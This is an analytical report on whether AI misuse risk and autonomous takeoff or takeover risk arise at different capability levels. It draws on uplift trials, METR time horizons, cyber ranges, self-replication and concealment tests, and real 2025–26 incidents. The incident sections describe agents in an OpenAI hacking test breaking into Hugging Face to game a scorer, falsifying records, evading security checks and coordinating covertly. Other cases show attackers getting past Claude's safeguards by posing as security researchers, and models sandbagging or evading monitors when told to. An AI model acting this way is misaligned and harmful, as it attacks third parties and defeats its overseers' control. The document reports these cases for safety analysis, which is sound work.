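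Deciding what to do next is harder. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 per cent of the criteria for a good answer. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed, but they rarely chose the right experiment unprompted. The test has only 20 tasks, and each agent tried each task once. In a survey of 300 industry leaders cited by R&D World, only 1 per cent thought AI was delivering value at the laboratory bench, compared with 54 per cent for regulatory paperwork. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes similar findings by Google, Google DeepMind and the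 Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Automated laboratories might help an AI acting alone even more than they help a malicious person, because the AI has no hands to do even clumsy lab work. Hiring robots would remove much of the advantage that the researcher attributed to human help. The AI would still need to hide, because a company that runs other people's experiments can check who its customers are and what they are ordering. CSIS recommends screening both customers and genetic sequences in orders for biological synthesis.

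### Where the misuse threshold lies

The researcher was right that physical work matters. Models that made novices four times as accurate on computer-based tasks improved novices' laboratory work only modestly, if at all. But this also weakens the researcher's case for an interval between the two thresholds. If a model can outscore virologists on a test and still be little help to a novice in the laboratory, serious misuse by novices requires more capability than test scores suggest, so the misuse threshold is closer to the takeoff threshold.

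In the earlier table of five invented models, C and D posed a risk of misuse but not of takeoff, because weapons work became dangerous at a score of 60. If practical difficulties raised that threshold to 80, C and D would pose neither risk, and E would cross both thresholds at once, as the commenter claimed must happen.

AI research needs computers, not a biology laboratory, so takeoff could become possible before a novice can make a biological weapon. This could happen if each new model speeds up AI research more than the last while a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The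 experiment covered one narrow task and compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people worked than they would have without AI.

Skilled groups are a more likely counterexample to the commenter's claim than beginners. A model that saves such a group time or fills gaps in its knowledge could make a mass killing possible even if the model can do little AI research. But no published trial has had such a group do the physical work, and the experts' ratings of Mythos Preview are opinions about plans. Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate a numerical danger threshold for biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support one.

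Better evidence of this kind will arrive slowly. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. A conditional pause that depended on such trials would have to delay each new model for months or rely on quicker tests that are known to exaggerate what a novice can do.

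## Tests of AI systems working alone

Evaluators can test an AI system working alone much faster than they can run a trial with people. METR, for example, usually needs a week or two to run a new model through its main set of tasks. Such tests are relevant to both risks because a malicious user can ask an AI to do anything it could do by itself. The researcher in the 2023 exchange would be right only if the abilities that matter mainly to an AI without willing partners, such as hiding and finding helpers, lagged well behind the rest.

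### Sustained work

An AI carrying out a plan without human direction has to do long pieces of work correctly. The usual measure of this is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR gives a model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs it on each task six times. It also times skilled people on most of the tasks, then fits a curve relating the model's success to the time that people need. The curve has roughly this form:

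chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for several models, taken from METR's data in October 2026.

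| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The 80 per cent horizon is more informative about an AI acting alone, because nobody would be there to correct its mistakes. If a plan required ten 70-minute tasks to succeed, Opus 4.6 would complete it about 11 per cent of the time, assuming the tasks were independent. Trying again wouldn't always help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A human partner could take over the tasks the model always fails. The researcher didn't mention this form of human help,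 which matters even when a plan involves no physical work.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about 12 hours, not to how long a model can run unsupervised. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. The people in METR's comparison were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would have been quicker.

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough of METR's tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which made the limit of its abilities difficult to estimate. In April 2026, Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the model's horizon. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above that level. Reported values for the same model's 80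 per cent horizon range from about three hours to four, the figure in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, this might have distorted the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

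Equal multiples of the time horizon also aren't equal steps in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if a regulator knew the horizons at which misuse and takeoff became possible, they couldn't tell from the ratio how far apart the two thresholds were in capability.

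*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of tests that METR published in November 2026. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the old set. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, slightly slower than the 89-day doubling time that METR (2026) estimated in January for the period since 2024.

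The new tests also included work that requires judgement, and the models did much worse at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but choosing what to work on next is much harder to score.

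The same weakness may explain why AI agents do less well in real jobs than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded unaided at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. This implies a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours, far short of a working week. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. But he notes an estimate that an expert in a field may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. That could account for much of the gap, because the same work would count as a much shorter task if measured by the expert's time.

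These results support the researcher more than the length of the horizons might suggest. Someone who uses an AI to cause harm can choose the goal, notice that an approach is failing and decide what to try next. An AI acting alone would have to do these things itself, perhaps for months, and the tests suggest that current models are worst at them.

### Breaking into networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI agents can hack on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and pursues it by itself over many steps. On one range, "The Last Ones", the agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a company's network.

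| Model | Completed attacks, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 |
| A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |

These figures are rough because there were so few attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between 7 and 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate between 26 and 88 per cent. The newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore be no better than the older one.

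The number of steps helps explain why the ability to complete the whole attack can appear suddenly. If an agent had a 90 per cent chance of success at each step and could not retry, it would complete all 32 steps only 3 per cent of the time. Raising its chance at each step to 96 per cent would raise its overall chance to 27 per cent. An evaluator who tested only individual steps would see a small improvement, even though the agent had become about eight times as likely to complete the attack for a criminal.

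Anterola and colleagues consider the simulation the best public stand-in for autonomous hacking ability, but not a direct estimate of how often criminals would succeed. They point out that every attempt starts with the same access to the network, so the test doesn't measure the ability to get in. The simulation also has no defenders to notice the intrusion and respond, so it measures little of the ability to hide, which is the main thing that would separate an AI acting alone from one working for a criminal.

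Another test uses real software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol at three of the four levels of difficulty. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, some in widely used software. It still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any at the highest level, "elite". On this evidence, a network that either model failed to break into would be protected from an unsupervised agent, but a skilled hacker using the model might still break in by doing the parts the model could not.

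In September 2026 AISI reported that Astra, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent. Supply-chain attacks compromise software that other systems depend on. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off.

The comparison doesn't show which model was more inclined to attack. Completing an attack takes both capability and propensity, so Sol might have tried as often and failed more. A regulator also can't rely on a single test to compare their propensities. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts AISI's findings with OpenAI's announcement, in which Astra never went beyond the authorised target and Sol did 48 per cent of the time. Both results could be correct, since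 a model may stay within its limits in one setting and not in another. But a regulator who saw only OpenAI's figures would think Astra much the safer model, which is the opposite of what AISI's findings suggest.

AISI's result is stronger evidence against the researcher's position than the completed attacks on "The Last Ones", where the agent was doing what its testers had asked. Astra used the skills that a criminal would want in attacks that nobody had requested, as agents have also done in real intrusions. The model only had to go beyond its task, not develop grand aims of its own.

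### Self-replication

An AI that escaped from its developer would need to copy itself and keep itself running. The researcher's trigger for a conditional pause was meant to detect this ability. AISI later divided the problem into smaller tasks: obtaining money and computers, obtaining the model's own weights, installing them elsewhere and staying there. Between 2023 and 2025, the best models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent. AISI still thought that a real-world attempt to self-replicate was unlikely to succeed.

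Both statements can be true because a model would have to succeed at every part in turn. With a 60 per cent chance at each of four parts, it would complete the sequence only 13 per cent of the time, even if real conditions were as easy as the test. That judgement dates from 2025, and models have since improved greatly at hacking and long software tasks. An escaped system would need both skills, so the judgement gives no reassurance about the models of late 2026.

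In a forum discussion of self-replicating AI, one participant argued that survival depends on whether a copy can earn more than its hardware costs. If renting hardware for one copy costs a dollar an hour, a copy that reliably earns more than that can pay for itself and start others, which can do the same. A copy that earns less eventually runs out of money. A small improvement in earning power could therefore take the number of copies from zero to very large, although the number would presumably level off when the copies ran out of customers or hardware.

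Another participant pointed out that legitimate businesses will also use AI to earn money, rent computers and start more copies. Competition among them should push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the computing, leaving little profit for an escaped system. This answers the suggestion that such a system could support itself by undercutting AI companies, but it doesn't apply if the system steals its computing power, as someone else in the discussion expected. Survival might then depend mostly on how well the model hacks, which would bring this threshold close to the one for serious cybercrime.

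The participants also disagreed about how dangerous an escaped system would be. The sceptics thought it would have to operate on the fringes of society and evade everyone who tried to shut it down. They thought it would also have to improve itself as fast as the leading companies improved their systems, with far fewer computers than they had. They were more worried about the millions of AI systems that people would deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks, including AI research. Others replied that an escaped system could steal the companies' improved models, or that it might overtake the companies if they slowed down for safety.

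One of the sceptics said that self-replication tests began mainly as a benchmark, because self-replication is easy to measure and rises roughly in step with other dangers, and that people had come to mistake the benchmark for the danger itself. Another participant still found the test useful as a limit, because a system that can't survive by itself is probably not an immediate danger. That is a reasonable way to use the test for takeover after an escape. But it is little help in judging takeoff inside a company, where an AI doing research already has a place to run and staff who want to keep it running. A takeoff could therefore happen before the researcher's trigger goes off.

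### Concealment

In 2025, Google DeepMind tested models for two abilities related to concealment. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings. None of the models had enough of either to cause concern, but they are now well behind the leading models, and later results are less reassuring.

Some tests concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on capabilities and safety released with the model in February 2026, describes a preliminary assessment by the testing group Apollo Research. The model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo thought it would need many more experiments to learn much about the model's aims. If a model can distinguish tests from other situations, its good behaviour in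 a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The remarks don't mean that Opus 4.6 was hiding anything.

OpenAI's tests of Astra went further by telling the model to conceal what it was doing. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could then sandbag without detection and could sometimes evade the company's monitors during simulated sabotage. OpenAI stressed that it had pushed the model to do this. It found no evidence that Astra hides secret messages in its written reasoning, and in broader tests the model was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model was also significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic office work. Even so, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend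 on reading its reasoning.

Astra's result therefore shows capability without much sign of propensity, but the capability alone is a problem for the conditional pause. The researcher had expected a pause to take effect before evaluators had to assess a model that could sandbag, but it didn't, and they now have to assess one. A low score on a dangerous task might mean that the model can't do it or that it chose not to, and evaluators need other evidence to tell which.

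The result also blurs the researcher's distinction between an AI that has to hide and one that doesn't. Astra hid because people told it to, and a criminal inside an AI company, or a customer trying to get past the company's monitors, could give the same instruction. Being able to hide is therefore useful for misuse too. An AI acting alone still depends on hiding much more, because that is its only way to keep its developer from intervening.

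How much planning a model could hide depends partly on how much it can do without writing down its reasoning. *Think Fast*, an earlier study of this ability using data up to April 2026, predicted that models might pass a time horizon of seven minutes without written reasoning by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated Astra's time horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, and most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, but even the low end of 8 minutes exceeds the seven minutes predicted for 2028. AISI's own estimate, which covered only mathematics, was 30 minutes.

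By comparison, Astra can do tasks about a working week long when it can write out its reasoning. That is about 80 times as long as half an hour, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks. If the gap is close to that large, Astra could work out a short deception privately but would probably have to write down much of a long plan. People could then find the plan if they read the right text and the model had not disguised it. This protection is shrinking quickly, and thezvi noted in *AI #196* in late November 2026 that OpenAI had already released a successor, Astra 6.2.

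### Persuading and hiring people

An AI without willing partners could persuade people to help it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

An AI acting alone would lack money, among other things, so this result weakens the argument from human help. But giving money takes a moment and carries no risk. Helping to build a weapon would take months and could lead to prison, and the AI would need its helpers to stay loyal the whole time. The scenario of an AI founding a cult requires that kind of commitment, and an experiment on donations can't show whether an AI could win it.

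An AI with money might be able to hire people without having to persuade them of anything, since people do unfamiliar jobs for strangers every day, but the evidence on this is much thinner. In 2023 ARC Evals reported that GPT-4 had got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 misled the worker about why it needed help. A researcher had to operate the web browser for it, and the job took very little effort. The case shows that an AI can get a small favour from someone who doesn't know what it is for, but not that it could choose skilled staff, supervise their work and notice when they had done it badly, which are also tasks that depend on judgement.

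### How far apart the risks lie in hacking and in biology

In hacking, the capability thresholds for misuse risk and takeoff risk lie close together, because a criminal and an unsupervised agent need almost the same ability. The agents that completed "The Last Ones" had no human help, and a criminal would have to add only a target, a way into the network and the intent to attack it. An agent acting for itself would also have to stay running and avoid detection. That might take considerably more capability if it had escaped, but much less if it was already working inside a company that had given it computers and network access.

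In practice, a criminal may face more obstacles than the agent does. AISI needed OpenAI's filters switched off to find out what Astra could do, and a paying customer can't ask for that. Staff at an AI company may run its models without the same filters. If so, filters could protect the public well from misuse of a model that could still make unrequested attacks during its developer's own work.

In biology, the need for laboratory work keeps the thresholds further apart. An AI acting alone would have to hire or recruit skilled people, or rent an automated laboratory, and then direct the work through many failures. The tests of persuasion and hiring involve far less demanding tasks than this, and models still choose the next experiment badly. The gap is therefore longest for skilled groups, which may need only advice. It is shorter for novices, who need so much help that a system able to guide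 them through the whole process might be close to managing hired workers by itself.

None of these tests measures takeover. They measure one ability at a time, mostly in simulations that last hours or days, and hardly any include people who are trying to stop the AI. A takeover would require combining many abilities against governments and companies that could change their defences as they learned what was happening. The tests therefore give better evidence that a model can't take over than that it can, because lacking one essential ability is enough to prevent it. The clearest such weakness at present is poor judgement over long projects. This weakness offers less protection against a takeoff, because a company that wants faster research can have its staff supply the judgement while its models do the rest.

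## What happened outside the laboratory in 2025 and 2026

In tests on simulated networks, a criminal and an unsupervised agent need almost the same hacking ability. Real cases allow a less artificial comparison. Since September 2025, people have used AI models to break into companies and governments, and AI agents have broken into companies during tests without anyone telling them to. Most public information about these cases comes from the models' developers, who choose what to disclose.

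### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

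Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. The human operators chose the targets and had to approve each move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operators for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operators for five to 20 minutes. The operators therefore supplied at most about 14 per cent of the working time in either example.

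The operators mattered more than the time they spent suggests, because Claude's findings needed checking. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An operator who spent a few minutes rejecting a false lead could save the campaign hours, and an agent working alone would have had nobody to do this.

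The campaign also complicates the researcher's point in the 2023 exchange that a misused AI need not hide anything from its user, because here the users hid their purpose from the AI. They told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they broke the operation into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. The deception worked until the volume of activity exposed them. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

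Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of the 80 to 90 per cent figure, which the company inferred partly from the speed and number of requests. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that security critics were sceptical. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of real attacks, now has an entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but it gives much the same account as Anthropic and doesn't independently confirm it.

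### The theft of Mexican government records

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, revealed the next large case. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an unknown person wrote to Claude in Spanish, told it to act as an elite hacker, and used it to find weaknesses in government networks and automate the theft of data. The stolen data totaled 150 gigabytes and included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million figure can't be a count of living residents.

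Later accounts differ on how long the campaign lasted and how many people carried it out. Claims Journal described about a month of activity, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* describes a campaign against nine agencies that lasted two and a half months and also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Live Science attributes it to a small group, but TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* describes a single attacker. SC Media reported that the tax authority and the national electoral institute denied that they had been breached.

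SC Media reports that Claude flagged requests to delete records of the intrusion, and that the attackers got round this by posing as authorised security researchers. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) describes a mix of manual work and AI automation that greatly shortened the time from first access to full control. Unlike an uplift trial, a real crime has no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the attack a competent hacker would have managed without AI.

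### The cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much wider set of cases, which the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases show who can now run a large operation, but they aren't typical of misuse because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones.

A French-speaking activist, working alone on stolen accounts, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search engine to look up supporters of a political movement by name. A group that included two Chinese undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and had AI agents search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective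 ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. One suspected affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

The most capable state group in the report, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. It also had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The AI was doing a good deal of the hiding for its users, which doesn't fit well with the researcher's picture of a misused AI that can leave concealment to others. However, an AI that must hide from its own developer faces a different opponent.

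In every case people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit. Anthropic adds that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation cheaper, faster and larger, but a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. This supports the researcher, since people can do considerable damage with an AI that has little autonomy. A system acting alone has no human direction to make up for limited autonomy.

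The misusers were also not using the strongest models. Anthropic's cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its more capable lines. It credits safeguards on those models, and access restrictions probably helped. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, partly by attacking about 30 AI companies in four days, but every attempt failed. The absence of Mythos from these cases is therefore better evidence of limited access than of how useful it would be to a criminal.

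None of the reported cases comes near the scale of serious misuse. The clearest financial figure for any of them is a demand for $1.5 to $2.5 million. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that, outside hacking, Anthropic also stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. A blocked attempt shows that somebody was interested, but not whether the model could have given them enough help to succeed.

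### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, during tests of the agents' hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as taking dangerous actions "that no human directed". About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were copies of Sol.

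In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden code. Many of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. So the attack came overwhelmingly from agents that had no legitimate way to succeed but kept trying.

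OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but they found ways to reach the internet and to use a software store they all shared as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the message board. Of the 533 that were active there as the attack gathered pace, more than 90 per cent took part in it.

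Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden codes the test required, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a code obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its code, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

In the process, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected passwords to several internal systems. They used another company's customer as a staging post. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

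The agents had no human accomplices, but they worked together. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. In hacking, then, other agents can replace some of the human help that the researcher thought a misaligned system would lack. Testing one agent at a time may also place a model below a threshold that many copies working together would cross.

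### What the agents concealed

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this seldom stopped them. A few withdrew, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would have meant manipulating a real person. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of agents' work and found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none had done so.

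At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions to fool the automated scorer. About 7 per cent succeeded in at least one place, though every instance the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. Agents also evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face whenever a check blocked their next step. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, and they left their reasoning where a human could have read the whole plan.

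The agents didn't need to hide what they were doing, because OpenAI had not switched on the monitors for these tests that it normally uses to check the written reasoning of many of its models. It later calculated that its current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during training, and the alert that exposed them came 68 days later, on 19 July. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that OpenAI missed.

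The researcher assumed that an AI working against its developer's wishes must be good at concealment. These agents managed for more than two months with very little concealment. An AI needs to hide less when people watch it less closely, so a careless developer lowers the capability level at which an agent can cause harm.

### How people regained control

People stopped the agents, but partly by luck. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think that some unrelated process ended their runs. The next day Hugging Face locked out the rest. Other agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster before the company's staff noticed and began shutting down the tests.

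OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The agents were still in a weak position. They ran on OpenAI's computers and disappeared when their runs ended, and they lost much of their access once somebody revoked the passwords. To take over, they would have to survive both the end of their runs and the loss of those passwords. Their aim was also very narrow, so the incident gives little idea of how far they could have got if they had tried to escape or gain lasting power.

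The public record of the incident has relevant gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to focus on 7 to 13 July, which left out the training in which the behaviour arose and the later attack on OpenAI itself. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although the investigators wrote that, apart from omissions they had marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not question the main model, and they had to rely on copies of Sol to read most of the material. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

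The investigation's scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had said beforehand that a proper inquiry should cover this and the causes in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access officials get after an air crash.

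### Other unrequested attacks

There were other cases besides Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic used internally had broken into real organisations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Mythos-class models were thus involved in an unrequested attack during Anthropic's own testing in the same months that Anthropic found no criminal using them to hack.

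Further reports described how some of OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and how others had attacked a software repository. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records several corrections to OpenAI's early account. OpenAI added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. It also said that its Astra model had not been involved at Hugging Face, and that the incidents involving AISI and the testing company Irregular were separate.

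### The cases side by side

| Case | Who set the goal | What people did | Who hid, and from whom | Harm | Was control regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | State-sponsored operators | Chose targets, approved attacks and thefts, checked results | Operators hid their purpose from Claude and Anthropic | A handful of break-ins | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | One attacker or a small group | Directed the AI and did some of the hacking | Attackers posed as authorised researchers | 150 gigabytes of data, by Gambit's account; agencies dispute it | The campaign ended, but the data was gone |
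| Russian espionage group, 2025–26 | The group | Made each targeting decision and refined the system | AI helped hide malware from victims' defences | Over 300,000 identity records and mail from at least eight organisations | Anthropic disrupted its use of Claude |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–26 | Criminals seeking money | Set general aims and demanded payment | Some criminals used victims' AI accounts as cover | Over a terabyte from one company; data from about 200 customers of another | Anthropic banned linked accounts |
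| French-speaking activist, 2026 | The activist | Chose targets and published data | Activist blended in with the owners of stolen accounts | Break-ins at 14 or more organisations | Anthropic disrupted the campaign |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI set a hacking test; agents chose the victim | Set up the test; nobody helped with the attack | Agents evaded automated checks, rarely people | Limited private data and many passwords | Yes, partly by chance |

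The two kinds of case seem to have required similar skills. In both, AI found a way in, used stolen passwords to go further and collected data, whether people or agents had chosen the target. The agents at Hugging Face did this without the approvals and checks that GTG-1002's operators had supplied. If a model can do all this unasked, its developer can hardly claim that it is dangerous only when criminals use it. This is the best evidence so far for the commenter's view that the two risks can't be separated, at least in hacking.

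The table compares ordinary computer crime with an ordinary computer break-in by agents. This falls well short of proving the commenter's claim, which concerned serious misuse and full takeoff. The criminals did not cause damage on that scale, and the agents did not come near taking power. The thresholds for ordinary crime and an ordinary break-in may be close together while the thresholds for catastrophe are far apart, because stealing a government's records and displacing a government are very different tasks.

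None of the agents set off a takeoff either. They worked together on research projects, with assignments and shared tools, but the research was about cheating on a test and did nothing to improve the next model. If anything, the incident slowed OpenAI's work, since the company paused some of its training afterwards.

The dates somewhat support the researcher's view. GTG-1002 was active in September 2025, seven months before the earliest of Anthropic's accidental break-ins and ten months before the one at Hugging Face. The misusers also mostly used weaker models. We would expect such a gap if the argument from human help is right.

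But the gap might have other causes. Criminals had been using AI agents on real networks for months, while developers' agents normally worked in closed test environments and could attack outsiders only if they got out. Developers might also have missed earlier incidents, since Anthropic's April break-ins didn't become public until the end of July. Nobody can see misuse of open models that people run privately, so serious cases of misuse could be missing from the record.

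### Failing alignment or missing precautions

AI safety researchers mostly read the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment. The agents knew that OpenAI hadn't authorised what they were doing and did it anyway, and nearly all the agents on the message board when the attack took off joined in. OpenAI found that related behaviour, such as probing systems that were out of bounds and sending unauthorised messages, had become more common during training. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The worry is that later agents will learn to cover their tracks before anyone notices a problem.

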